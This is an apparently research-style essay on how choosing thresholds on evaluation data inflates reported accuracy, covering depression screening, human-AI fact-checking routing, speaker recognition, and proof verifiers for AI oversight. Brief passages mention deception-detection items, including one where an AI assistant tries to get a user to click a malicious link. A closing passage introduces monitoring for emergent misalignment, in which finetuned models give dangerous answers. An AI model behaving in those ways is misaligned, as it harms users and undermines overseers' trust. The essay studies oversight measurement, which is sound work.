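In samples of 100 participants, the best threshold ranged from 2 to 21. It was 8 in 17% of samples and between 7 and 9 in 45%. Half of the people without depression score 3 or more, so a threshold of 2 would flag most of them. Three quarters of those with depression score 18 or less, so a threshold of 21 would miss at least that share. In samples of 1,000 participants, the best threshold ranged from 5 to 11. It was 8 in 33% of samples and between 7 and 9 in 79%.

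The average specificity error was near zero because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In samples whose best threshold was 5 or lower, specificity was 16 to 17 points below its value in the population at a threshold of 8. In samples whose best threshold was 11 or higher, it was 9 to 11 points above that value. Sensitivity showed the opposite pattern.

The best thresholds in published studies vary in much the same way. They ranged from 3 to 18 in the 100 original PHQ-9 studies, and Thiele and Hirschfeld cite a review of another questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory, in which 27 studies found 17 different thresholds between 7 and 27. Researchers who get an unusual threshold often conclude that their patients need a special one. Levis and colleagues argue that the unusual result is often due to chance, because the thresholds in their own samples differed even though the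 samples all came from one population. Small samples are normal in this field. A review of 172 screening studies found a median of 194 participants.

A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a stable threshold. *PIVKA-II and hematological parameters in hepatocellular carcinoma and non-malignant chronic liver disease* (2026) tests a blood marker for liver cancer with a *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the study's own data rather than from a larger population. The AUROC was 0.75 and its optimism was less than 0.001, which is unsurprising because the researchers had nothing to tune. But the threshold with the highest Youden index ranged from 59 to 716 units in the middle 95% of the bootstrap samples.

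### Why the rarer class carries most of the optimism

In a sample of 100 people, ten of whom have depression, each person with depression changes sensitivity by 10 points, while each person without it changes specificity by only 1.1. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 8 to 7 catches one more person with depression and wrongly flags four more people without it. The Youden index gains 10 points from sensitivity and loses 4.4 from specificity, so the lower threshold is chosen because one person with depression happened to score 7 instead of 8.

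At the population's best threshold, the standard error is 12.6 points for sensitivity, which is estimated from ten cases, and 4.1 points for specificity, which is estimated from 90 non-cases. The Youden index weights the two rates equally, so about 90% of its variance comes from sensitivity. When a threshold scores best by chance, most of the chance error is therefore in its sensitivity. In the samples of 100, sensitivity accounted for 6.4 of the 7.0 points of overshoot, but the close match with 90% is partly a coincidence, because the overshoot figures also depend on where the chosen thresholds lay.

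Levis and colleagues give this imbalance in numbers as the first reason for the asymmetry. The second is that the scores of people with depression follow a bell curve around 13, while other people's scores cluster near the bottom of the scale, with a long tail upwards. Their study doesn't separate the effects of these two causes.

### The Edinburgh scale and artificial data

Much of the same team had already run this experiment on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a ten-question form for women during pregnancy and after birth. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (Bhandari, Levis and colleagues, 2021) used data from 49 studies with 13,255 participants, of whom 1,625 (12.3%) had major depression. The best threshold in this population was 11, with a sensitivity of 78.7% and a specificity of 83.4%.

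Tuning raised average sensitivity by 6.5, 4.2, 1.8 and 1.4 points at the same four sample sizes. Specificity was 1.0 to 1.3 points below the population's value at all four sizes. With the threshold fixed at 11, no average error exceeded 0.2 points. These results are very close to those for the PHQ-9, which makes it less likely that they depend on one questionnaire. But the two studies share authors and a method, so they would share any flaw in the design.

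The best threshold was somewhat easier to find on the Edinburgh scale. The share of samples whose best threshold was 11 rose from 30% with 100 participants to 71% with 1,000. Even with 1,000 participants, only a third of the PHQ-9 samples gave the population's best threshold, 8. Presumably the thresholds next to 8 are almost as good, so missing it makes little difference.

Before these two studies, researchers had mostly used artificial scores. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) varied the sample size, the share of people with the disease and the shape of the score distributions, and again chose thresholds by the Youden index. When true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies with 40 participants showed about 90% for each, and studies with 200 showed 86%. At a given sample size, the shape of the distributions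 made little difference.

In that example both rates rise by the same amount, as expected from the argument about standard errors when the two groups are the same size. The errors in the depression studies are therefore lopsided because cases are rare, not because of tuning itself.

Leeflang and colleagues also tried three less direct ways of choosing the threshold and estimating its accuracy. One assumed a particular distribution for the scores, one smoothed the ROC curve, and one left out each participant in turn. These methods were less prone to bias, but did worse when their assumptions were false. Thiele and Hirschfeld likewise report from earlier work that taking the raw maximum gives more bias and variance than smoothing, or than assuming normally distributed scores when that assumption is true.

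### What resampling can't measure

These studies measure the size and direction of the error when new data are of the same kind as the old. They exclude distribution shift by design, because every sample comes from the population that also supplies the correct answer. In practice, both the patients and the interviews may differ from those in the study. In the original PHQ-9 analysis, the best threshold was 10 in studies that used semi-structured interviews and 8 in those that used fully structured ones, which are designed for interviewers without clinical training. A clinic could choose a threshold using one kind of interview and apply it where the other kind defines depression, and resampling from the mixed pool would not reveal the resulting error. Levis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their simulation with studies that used one particular semi-structured interview,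 but this shows only that the optimism doesn't depend on mixing the interviews.

The researchers also tuned only one number in the simulations, the threshold. The nine questions and the way of adding up the answers were the same in every sample, so the researchers chose among fewer than 30 neighbouring thresholds. Tuning several parameters at once creates more combinations that could score well by chance.

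van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, studied an extreme case, in which researchers fit a whole prediction model and then test it on the same patients. They used enlarged versions of three patient datasets and measured optimism as the AUROC on the patients used for fitting minus the AUROC on others. On the brain injury data, logistic regression, a simple method with few parameters, needed about 20 cases for each predictor to bring the optimism below 0.01. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can follow much more complicated patterns, usually stayed above that level with more than 200. Fitting a model is not the same as tuning a verifier, since it changes the scores themselves. But it suggests that the 1.8 points that remained with 1,000 PHQ-9 participants are no guide to a search over prompts, voting rules and thresholds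 together.

### From patients to AI outputs

None of these studies involved AI. Applying them to oversight is an inference, based on the fact that a verifier also uses a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and that bad outputs are often as rare as depression was in these samples. If a team tests a verifier of similar quality on 100 outputs, ten of them bad, and picks the threshold with the highest Youden index, the detection rate it reports would probably be about six percentage points too high on average. With 100 bad outputs among 1,000, the error would be closer to one or two points.

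The number of bad outputs affects the standard error much more than the total number of outputs does. At the PHQ-9's accuracy, the Youden index has a standard error of 13.2 points with ten bad outputs and 90 good ones. Adding 900 more good outputs lowers it only to 12.6 points. A set of 50 bad and 50 good outputs gives a standard error of 7.8 points with a tenth as many labels as the set of 1,000. A team that can get only a few hundred expert labels would therefore do better to look for more bad outputs to label, if it can find them without changing what kind they are.

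The inference is weaker for teams that use another criterion, such as a false alarm limit, because the error can then fall in the false alarm rate instead. Tuning would probably overstate a weaker verifier's accuracy more than it did the PHQ-9's, because the weaker verifier's scores for good and bad outputs overlap more. A team that finds different best thresholds for code and essays, with 100 labelled outputs of each, should consider whether the difference is due to chance before using separate settings.

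## An oversight experiment that chose its threshold on its own evaluation set

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, sending people the sentences the AI was least confident about gave more accurate verdicts than using either the AI or people alone. The researchers tuned the threshold for sending a sentence, 0.62, on the same sentences they used for scoring, but they published enough detail to estimate roughly how much of the improvement could come from that choice.

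### How sentences reach people

The AI is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to check facts. The sentences it checks come from answers that Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI's confidence is the share of its runs that agree on the more common verdict. With 33 usable runs, confidence is 0.61 if 20 runs agree and 0.64 if 21 agree, so at a threshold of 0.62, people rate the sentence only if 20 or fewer runs agree.

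In the first round, 475 people recruited online rated all 1,918 sentences without help, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 usable ratings. Because people had rated every sentence, the researchers could later calculate the combined accuracy at any threshold without collecting more data.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences with confidence up to 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
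| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Combination | 89.3% | 71.3% |

(An appendix gives 84.7% for the people's majority vote on all the sentences in the same round. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are below the AI's.)

The combination uses the AI's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences, so the whole improvement comes from the 280. People got about 30 more of those right than the AI did, which raises accuracy across all 1,918 sentences by about 1.6 percentage points.

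### The choice of 0.62

In an appendix, Jain and colleagues call 0.62, the threshold where the combined accuracy peaked, "the previously selected optimal level". They compare the combination at that threshold with the AI alone and report *p* = .012. Their test, a logistic regression, models the chance that a verdict is right and allows for some sentences being harder than others.

That *p*-value would be appropriate if the researchers had fixed 0.62 before seeing any ratings. It doesn't account for the other thresholds they could have picked if the ratings had come out differently. A second test, in which people beat the AI on the 280 sentences (*p* = .006), has the same problem, because the chosen threshold determines which sentences are in that group.

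Choosing the threshold on the evaluation data also means that the combination can't look worse than the AI alone on that data, even if people contribute nothing. A threshold below 0.5 sends no cases to people and gives exactly the AI's own accuracy, so the best threshold must do at least as well.

### What selection alone could produce

Suppose people and the AI were equally accurate on the 611 sentences with confidence up to 0.75. As the threshold rises, people take over these sentences from the AI one by one. Each sentence adds one correct verdict if people are right and the AI is wrong, removes one in the opposite case, and otherwise changes nothing. The number of correct verdicts gained is then a random walk like the one for worthless scores, except that it doesn't have to end at zero, and the best threshold is again where the walk is highest.

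If people and the AI disagree on *m* sentences, the walk has *m* steps and its highest point averages about √(2*m*/π) − ½. The paper doesn't report *m*, so the table covers a range of values. On the 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 45% of these. Disagreement is probably somewhat rarer on the rest of the 611 sentences, where the AI is more often right.

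| Share of the 611 sentences on which people and AI disagree | Average gain at the best threshold | Chance of a gain of 30 sentences or more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 points | 3% |
| 40% | 0.6 points | 6% |
| 50% | 0.7 points | 9% |

This rough calculation does not appear in the paper. It assumes that the two sides are equally good at every confidence level up to 0.75, that sentences are independent, and that the researchers could stop the walk at any sentence. If they only compared thresholds in steps of 0.01, the average gain would be about 0.1 points lower.

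The reported gain of 1.6 points is more than twice what selection alone would produce on average, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation. But the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value of .012 suggests. If the threshold had been fixed in advance, the chance of so large a difference in the combination's favour arising by luck would be half of .012, or 0.6%. Accounting for the choice of threshold raises that chance to roughly 3% to 9%.

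If people really are better on the low-confidence sentences, choosing the threshold after seeing the results inflates the gain less, because luck has less influence on which threshold comes out best. Suppose the true gain rises to 25 sentences at the best threshold and falls just as fast beyond it. The overstatement would then average about 0.4 points, and the true gain at the chosen threshold would be about 1.2 points rather than 1.6. I find this more plausible than either extreme, though it depends on a guess about the shape of the curve.

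### The evidence that the gain is real

The combination beat the AI over a range of thresholds below 0.74, and the difference was statistically significant over part of that range. The result at 0.62 was therefore not an isolated spike, which would have been a clear sign of luck.

However, a broad range of thresholds that beat the AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their sentences. If people are no better than the AI, their lead over it changes roughly like a random walk as the threshold moves, and a random walk that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. By the arcsine law, about one random walk in five spends more than 90% of its length above its starting point. A team could therefore see almost every threshold beat the AI even if people were no better.

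The later rounds of ratings are better evidence because Jain and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.62 when they collected new ratings. In one round, people could see web evidence that the AI had found, and the combination scored 91.3%. In another, people worked without help, but many had already practised the task, and the combination scored 90.3%. The AI alone still scored 87.7%, so the gain grew from 1.6 points to 3.6 and 2.6 points. If lucky ratings had produced most of the original gain, the gain should have shrunk in the new rounds.

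But the raters had also improved. Their individual accuracy without help on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the round with practised raters. Better raters would increase the gain even if part of the original 1.6 points had been luck, so the larger gains don't show how much of those 1.6 points came from luck.

In the round with practised raters, people again rated every sentence, and the researchers looked for the best threshold separately for each of four groups. Some groups saw only the AI's evidence, and others also saw its reasoning and verdicts.

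| What practised raters saw | Combined accuracy at 0.62 | Best threshold | Combined accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% | 0.70 | 90.4% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% | 0.70 | 90.7% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% | 0.70 | 89.7% |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 88.9% | 0.72 | 89.2% |

Choosing a new threshold for each group would have raised the reported accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Since 0.62 was fixed before these ratings came in, the difference shows the gain from tuning on them. That gain is reassuringly small, but it leaves out any luck that carried over from the first round.

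### Why new ratings refresh only part of the noise

People's measured advantage on the 280 sentences depends on which sentences happened to be in the evaluation set, how the AI's runs on them turned out, and who rated them. Each round of new ratings changed only the raters, while the sentences, the AI's verdicts and the correct labels stayed the same.

Suppose the AI is right 63% of the time when its confidence is this low, but by chance got only 60.5% of these 280 sentences right. Every round would then overstate people's advantage by the same 2.5 points. An error of this size would not be unusual, since the standard error of the AI's accuracy on 280 sentences is 2.9 points.

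The new ratings replace only part of the noise in the measured difference between people and the AI. As a rough estimate, if all 280 sentences were equally hard for people, and people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the ratings would account for about 46% of the variance in that difference and the AI's unchanged verdicts for the other 54%.

The ratings' true share is probably smaller, because some sentences are hard for nearly everyone. In the round that gave 91.3%, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. If raters made mistakes independently, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tend to get the same sentences wrong, so a new group would repeat many of the old group's mistakes.

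The same problem affects an argument in the appendix. Jain and colleagues found the same best thresholds for evidence-assisted raters in two rounds, and take this as a sign that the peaks in accuracy were not due to chance. But if the AI happened to do badly on sentences just below a threshold, combined accuracy would peak there in both rounds.

A full test would use new sentences, new runs of the AI and new expert labels, and would keep the threshold at 0.62. The researchers leave for future work the question of how well the method generalises.

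### The best of nine forms of assistance

The kind of evidence that people saw in the 91.3% round had itself done best in an earlier comparison. Jain and colleagues had tested nine ways of showing the AI's work, each with its own group of about 72 raters, and had a tenth group work without help. One form showed only search results, and another added quotations that the AI had selected as evidence. Others included the AI's reasoning, verdicts or confidence in various combinations. In a form called debate, raters saw one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

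On the 280 sentences, individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time, and those who saw search results and evidence were right 73.3% (*p* = .023). None of the other eight forms of help made a significant difference. Accuracy with debate was 64.9%, slightly lower than with no help.

Picking the best of nine forms of assistance has the same effect as picking the best of several prompts. The researchers found that the best form raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and their regression implies a standard error of about 2.6 points for the difference between an assisted group and the unassisted one. If none of the nine forms had any effect, the best would still have appeared to raise accuracy by about 2.8 points on average. The chance that at least one of them would have appeared to raise it by 6.0 points or more is at most about 10%.

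Evidence may also plausibly work better than the other kinds of assistance because it can help people without telling them what to conclude. When the AI's own verdict was right, seeing the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and about 61.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did even better when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. These results come from the same ratings used to pick the winner, so they aren't independent support for it.

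The researchers then used the winning form to collect new ratings from 264 people. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 75.1%, slightly higher than before. Taken alone, this looks like a successful re-test of the form.

No unassisted group worked alongside these 264 people. The researchers instead compared the resulting 91.3% with the 89.3% from the first round, and found the difference significant (*p* = .001). But they had opened the new round to everyone who had taken part before, and they acknowledge that practice may have helped. The extra two points may therefore reflect practice as well as the evidence.

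Two other comparisons did include unassisted raters under similar conditions. In one, the researchers offered a bonus for accurate work and used separate groups of raters, with the assisted group working a week later than the unassisted one. Raters who saw evidence were right 72.4% of the time and those without help 68.9%, a difference of 3.5 points that was not statistically significant. The other was the round with practised raters, where evidence raised the combined accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.5%, which corresponds to about 1.4 points on the 280 sentences that people handled.

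The measured benefit of evidence therefore fell from 6.0 points to 3.5 and then to about 1.4. Jain and colleagues attribute the last result to practice, since skilled raters need less help. Selection would also produce a decline, because the advantage of an option chosen for scoring best tends to shrink when it is measured again. The data can't separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

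### A second study with thresholds chosen on separate data

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea more widely and chose their thresholds on data they did not use for the final score. Rishub Jain, first author of the fact-checking study, also directed this project. It uses 1,886 items from nine sources, which test factual knowledge, reasoning, reading of long documents and detection of deceptive AI behaviour. Each deception item involves reading a transcript and judging whether an AI assistant is acting suspiciously.

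The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers averaged the stated confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer. They then adjusted the averages to match how often the AI was right. They left out one source with 300 items because the AI answered over 98% of those items correctly, leaving people little room to improve.

They divided the other 1,586 items into 634 for calibration and 952 for evaluation. For each group of datasets, they tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on the calibration items and kept the best one. On the evaluation items, the AI alone scored 68.9% and the people's majority vote scored 49.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, more than the AI alone.

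Even this design let some choices depend on the evaluation data. The 69.3% is the best result from three routing rules, and the researchers apparently picked it after seeing all three scores. The simple rule with one threshold scored 69.2%, and the other two, which also use people's confidence, both scored 69.3%. Picking the best rule added only about 0.1 points because nearly all items went to the AI whatever the rule. The researchers also seem to have chosen the confidence measure by how well it did on the evaluation items, which probably mattered little for the same reason.

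The difference between 1.6 and 0.4 points doesn't measure how much the earlier study overstated its result, because the tasks differ too much. People trailed the AI by 19 points here and by 7 on the fact-checking sentences. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, which limits what any routing rule could gain. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence also had an AUROC of about 0.5 for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could have identified which cases to send to people.

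The most comparable part of the evaluation is a set of 180 factual questions that require a web search. The AI alone scored 86.7% on them, and the combination, using a threshold chosen on other questions, scored 88.3%. This gain is about as large as the one Jain and colleagues reported, which is mildly encouraging, but it amounts to three questions, and looking for the dataset where the method worked best is also a form of selection.

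Xu and colleagues also tested routing on the items where the AI was least confident, with 69 items for calibration and 122 for evaluation. One of their rules has two thresholds, one for the AI's confidence and one for people's, and they searched 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs for each group of datasets. Some pairs leave every item to the AI, so the best pair could not score below the AI alone on the calibration items. On the evaluation items, the rule scored 36.1% and the AI alone scored 37.7%. The difference is only two items, but a study that tuned and scored the rule on the same items could not have found any loss.

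People were more accurate on these difficult items when they saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on items where the AI's answer was right (17.4 points). Where it was wrong, the improvement was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. In another form of assistance, the AI split each question into parts and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This failed on every deception item in the group. In one item, an assistant tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening, and the AI produced ten subtasks about gardening and none about the assistant's behaviour. On the full evaluation set, neither kind of assistance beat the 69.3% from combining the AI with unassisted people.

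Xu and colleagues also used the effect reported in the earlier fact-checking study, a gain of 1.6 points, to plan their sample size. They calculated that they needed 1,500 items for a 90% chance of detecting a gain that large. If the true gain was 1.2 points, they would have needed roughly 2,700. They had only 952 evaluation items because the rest went to calibration. This gave them about a 73% chance of detecting a gain of 1.6 points, and only about a 50% chance if the true gain was 1.2 points.

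## The same verifier scored with a test-chosen and a preset threshold

The two studies of sending cases to people differed too much to show what tuning on the evaluation set had added to their results. A cleaner comparison uses the same verifier, scores and evaluation set throughout. Researchers calculate the verifier's performance once at the threshold that does best on that set, and again at a threshold they fixed without using the set.

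The preset threshold can't score higher than the test-chosen one on the same data and by the same measure. On average, the gap between them is the overshoot plus the true performance lost because the preset threshold isn't the best one. A large gap can therefore come from a lucky evaluation result, a badly set preset threshold or both. If the gap is close to zero, neither can have contributed much.

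### Minimum and actual cost in speaker recognition

Speaker recognition has a long habit of reporting both numbers. NIST (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has run evaluations in this field since 1996. Eleven teams entered the 2024 round, as Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. In each trial, a system gets recordings of a known person and one new recording, and must decide whether that person is speaking in the new one. The detection rate is the share of recordings with the person in them that the system accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of other recordings that it accepts. NIST combines the two into a cost:

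cost = (1 − detection rate) + *β* × false alarm rate.

The weight *β* depends on how rarely the person is present. If the person is present in one trial in 100 and both kinds of error are equally bad, *β* is 0.99/0.01 = 99. NIST also calculates the cost for one trial in 200, where *β* is 199, and averages the two costs. A system that rejects every recording detects nobody and raises no false alarms, so its cost is 1. With *β* = 99, a system with a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 0.2% has a cost of 0.30 + 99 × 0.002, or about 0.50.

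The *minimum detection cost* uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost on the evaluation data. The *actual detection cost* uses a threshold that NIST publishes in advance. Systems must output a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the new recording is if the person is present than if absent. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior odds of 1 to 99 gives the odds that the person is present. With equal error costs, accepting has the lower expected cost when those odds exceed 1, which requires a likelihood ratio above 99. NIST therefore sets the threshold at ln 99, or 4.60, for the lower weight and at ln 199, or 5.29, for the higher one.

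This threshold needs no tuning, but it is right only if the scores are log-likelihood ratios. The teams have to use other data to convert their systems' raw scores into these ratios, a step called *calibration*. NIST supplied a development set with 20 speakers for this kind of work and sent out the evaluation recordings without the answers.

*The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24* (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues) and *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) give both costs for their teams' main audio systems. NIST prescribes the training data in the fixed condition, and teams may add their own data in the open condition.

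| Team and condition | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| JHU-MIT, fixed | 0.547 | 0.574 | 5% |
| JHU-MIT, open | 0.318 | 0.366 | 15% |
| ABC, fixed | 0.514 | 0.530 | 3% |
| ABC, open | 0.380 | 0.387 | 2% |

After the evaluation, Villalba and colleagues rescored one of their systems several times, changing only the calibration data. The calibration multiplied every score by one number and added another, which kept the scores in the same order, so the minimum cost stayed at 0.635. The actual cost was 0.637 with one calibration set and 1.030 with another, which is worse than rejecting every recording.

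The bad scores came from the 20 development speakers, whom the team had used both to adapt the system's voice-comparison component and to calibrate it. The *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent, was 2.25% on those speakers and 7.13% in the evaluation. The good scores came from adapting the system to ten of the speakers and scoring it on the other ten, where the equal error rate was 7.55%. In an experiment with calibration on training data, Nandakishore found the same kind of error on a smaller scale.

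With good calibration the gap is only 0.002, which suggests that choosing the threshold afterwards improves the score very little by luck in an evaluation this large. The wider gaps in the table are therefore probably due mostly to imperfect calibration. But Villalba and colleagues learned which calibration was best only from the evaluation results. During the competition they were unsure, so they blended several calibrations. With that blend, this system has an actual cost of 0.745.

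The choice between the two costs can change which system looks better. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, one of the JHU-MIT team's single systems in the open condition had a minimum cost of 0.500 and another had 0.555. At NIST's thresholds, the first system's cost was 0.668, well above the second's 0.559.

Other evaluations in the field report only figures whose thresholds were chosen on the test data. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) scored verification systems by minimum cost and equal error rate, and describes minimum cost as insensitive to calibration. That is a reason to use it, like AUROC, to measure how well the scores separate speakers. *Layer-aware TDNN* (2024) points out that both measures take their thresholds from the test data, and adds a version of the equal error rate whose threshold comes from validation data. In the neighbouring field of synthetic speech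 detection, *QBFF* (2026) reports the gap between actual and minimum cost as a separate result, which measures the extra cost of using a fixed threshold.

### Swept thresholds for checking proofs

Few comparisons of this kind exist in AI oversight, but Nie and colleagues made one for mathematical proofs. As before, their "TNR" is the detection rate and their "FNR" is the false alarm rate.

Nie and colleagues compare two verifiers built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In *voting*, the model judges the whole proof 16 times, and the score is the number of votes to reject it. In OSVerify, their own method, the model first lists possible errors by going through the proof as a whole and in smaller and smaller parts. It then votes 16 times on whether each listed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The score is the most yes votes any one error gets, because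 a single fatal error invalidates the proof.

One of Nie and colleagues' benchmarks, Putnam100, has 50 valid and 58 invalid proofs for problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. For the main results, they try every threshold on these 108 proofs and report the highest detection rate that keeps false alarms within a limit. A limit of 5% allows two false alarms among the 50 valid proofs. Voting then catches 38.4% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify catches 70.4%. With a 10% limit, the figures are 45.5% and 77.9%.

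These figures are averages over 2,000 random draws of votes from a larger recorded pool. The researchers choose the threshold again in every draw, so averaging doesn't remove the effect of choosing it on the test. Every draw also uses the same 108 proofs, so the published standard deviations include noise in the votes but not the noise from having so few proofs.

Nie and colleagues defend the sweep by arguing that it follows an established protocol, which compares methods by the best trade-offs they can reach, and that only the valid proofs determine the threshold. The second point is correct, because lowering the threshold can only catch more invalid proofs, so the best threshold is always the lowest one that the valid proofs allow. Choosing a threshold from good outputs alone leaves the detection rate unbiased and makes only the false alarm rate look too good.

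### The order-statistic rule

In an appendix, Nie and colleagues set the threshold as a user would have to, using 100 valid proofs from other Putnam problems. They use a rule from FactTest, an earlier method for detecting false statements by language models. They sort the 100 scores from lowest to highest, take the *k*-th as the threshold and reject only proofs that score above it. They choose *k* so that the true false alarm rate is unlikely to exceed the limit *τ*.

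Suppose scores never tie, and let *c* be the score that exactly a fraction *τ* of all valid proofs exceed. The true false alarm rate is above *τ* when the threshold falls below *c*. That happens when at least *k* of the 100 scores are below *c*. Each score is below *c* with probability 1 − *τ*, independently of the others, so

P(true rate > *τ*) = Σ C(100, *j*) (1 − *τ*)ʲ *τ*¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to 100.

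Nie and colleagues take the smallest *k* for which this probability is at most 10%. For a 5% limit and *k* = 99, the sum has two terms, 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006 and 100 × 0.95⁹⁹ × 0.05 = 0.031, which add to 3.7%. With *k* = 98, a third term of 0.081 brings the total to 11.8%, so *k* is 99. For a 10% limit, the probability is 5.8% at *k* = 95 and 11.7% at *k* = 94, so *k* is 95.

The rule is cautious by design. At *k* = 99, only one of the 100 valid proofs can score above the threshold, and by the Beta distribution described earlier, the true false alarm rate averages 2/101, or about 2%. The sweep gives less protection. By the same reasoning, if there are no ties and the threshold allows two false alarms among 50 valid proofs, the true rate averages 5.9% and exceeds 5% about 54% of the time.

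The rule also requires at least 45 valid proofs to set a threshold for a 5% limit. With fewer, 0.95 to the power of the number of proofs is above 0.10, and even the highest score in the calibration set is not a safe threshold. The other two benchmarks in the study have 37 and 35 valid proofs, which would be too few even if the researchers had used all of them for calibration and kept none for the test.

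### What happened with preset thresholds

| Limit | Verifier | Detection rate, swept threshold (average) | Preset threshold | Detection rate, preset threshold | False alarms, preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting | 38.4% | rejects nothing | 0% (0 of 58) | 0 of 50 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 70.4% | 16 votes | 77.6% (45 of 58) | 2 of 50 |
| 10% | Voting | 45.5% | 15 votes | 29.3% (17 of 58) | 1 of 50 |
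| 10% | OSVerify | 77.9% | 15 votes | 81.0% (47 of 58) | 3 of 50 |

At the 5% limit, voting passed every proof because at least two of the 100 calibration proofs were correct but got all 16 votes for rejection. The 99th score, which set the threshold, was therefore 16, and no proof can score above 16.

A threshold of 16 votes would have been useful. In another comparison in the study, rejecting a proof only if all 16 votes were against it caught 19.7% of the invalid proofs on average and stayed within the 5% limit on the test. But the rule didn't allow that threshold. If exactly two of the 100 valid proofs scored 16, a true false alarm rate of 5% would still produce two or fewer false alarms 11.8% of the time, just over the 10% risk that Nie and colleagues allowed. With an allowance of 12%, the rule would have set the threshold at 16 votes.

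OSVerify also came close to a detection rate of zero at the 5% limit. Its threshold landed at 16 votes, the top score, so at most one of the 100 calibration proofs could have scored 16, yet two of the 50 valid proofs in the test did. Together, these counts suggest that between 1.3% and 2% of valid proofs get the top score. If so, a new set of 100 valid proofs would include two or more with that score roughly 40% to 60% of the time, and OSVerify's detection rate would then be zero. Much of the gap between 0% and 77.6% is therefore due to one or two calibration proofs.

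OSVerify's advantage over voting is better supported. At 16 votes it caught 45 of the 58 invalid proofs, about four times as many as unanimous voting, with perhaps one more false alarm. It also did far better at the 10% limit, where both methods had a usable preset threshold.

### Why the two columns don't match

OSVerify appears to do better with the preset thresholds than with the test-chosen ones (77.6% against 70.4%, and 81.0% against 77.9%) because the two columns use different votes. One averages 2,000 draws of votes and the other uses a single recorded set. On identical votes, the preset threshold could not have scored higher, because the sweep would have included it and it would have been within the limit.

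The published counts allow a fairer comparison for OSVerify. On the recorded votes, a threshold of 16 gives two false alarms, while 15 gives three, or 6%, which exceeds the 5% limit. Tuning the threshold on those same votes would therefore also lead to 16 and a result of 77.6%, so the test-chosen and preset thresholds perform identically for this verifier at this limit.

A separate analysis of voting uses the first 16 recorded votes on each proof, probably the same votes as in the appendix. The threshold chosen by a sweep at the 5% limit catches 24 of the 58 invalid proofs (41.4%), while the preset threshold catches none.

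A gap of 41 points is not an estimate of optimism. Most of it is detection that the preset threshold gave up, partly for the sake of a guarantee that the sweep doesn't offer. The cost to a user would still be real. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of proofs that experts must read for each valid one they keep:

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − detection rate) / [*p*(1 − false alarm rate)],

where *p* is the share of submitted proofs that are valid. If one proof in 100 is valid, voting with the swept threshold leaves about 60 proofs to read for each valid one. With the preset threshold it leaves all 100. OSVerify leaves about 24 either way.

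The test can't confirm that either preset threshold keeps the false alarm rate within its limit. Two false alarms on 50 valid proofs is a rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 13.7%. If the true rate were 10%, twice the limit, a test of this size would still show two or fewer false alarms about 11% of the time. The detection rate of 77.6% is also uncertain, with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. The 100 valid proofs used to set the threshold, together with the rule's guarantee, are better evidence about false alarms than the 50 in the test.

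Using a sweep means assuming that a good threshold can always be found. Whole-proof voting gives some correct proofs the most suspicious score possible, so its threshold is hard to set at a strict limit, and a swept result does not show that weakness.

### A danger threshold fixed on calibration data

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) scores a monitor on snapshots of language models taken during training, whereas proof checkers are scored on finished work. Training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give dangerous answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The monitor measures how far a model's internal activity has moved along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking, and uses this to predict the share of the model's answers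 that would be misaligned.

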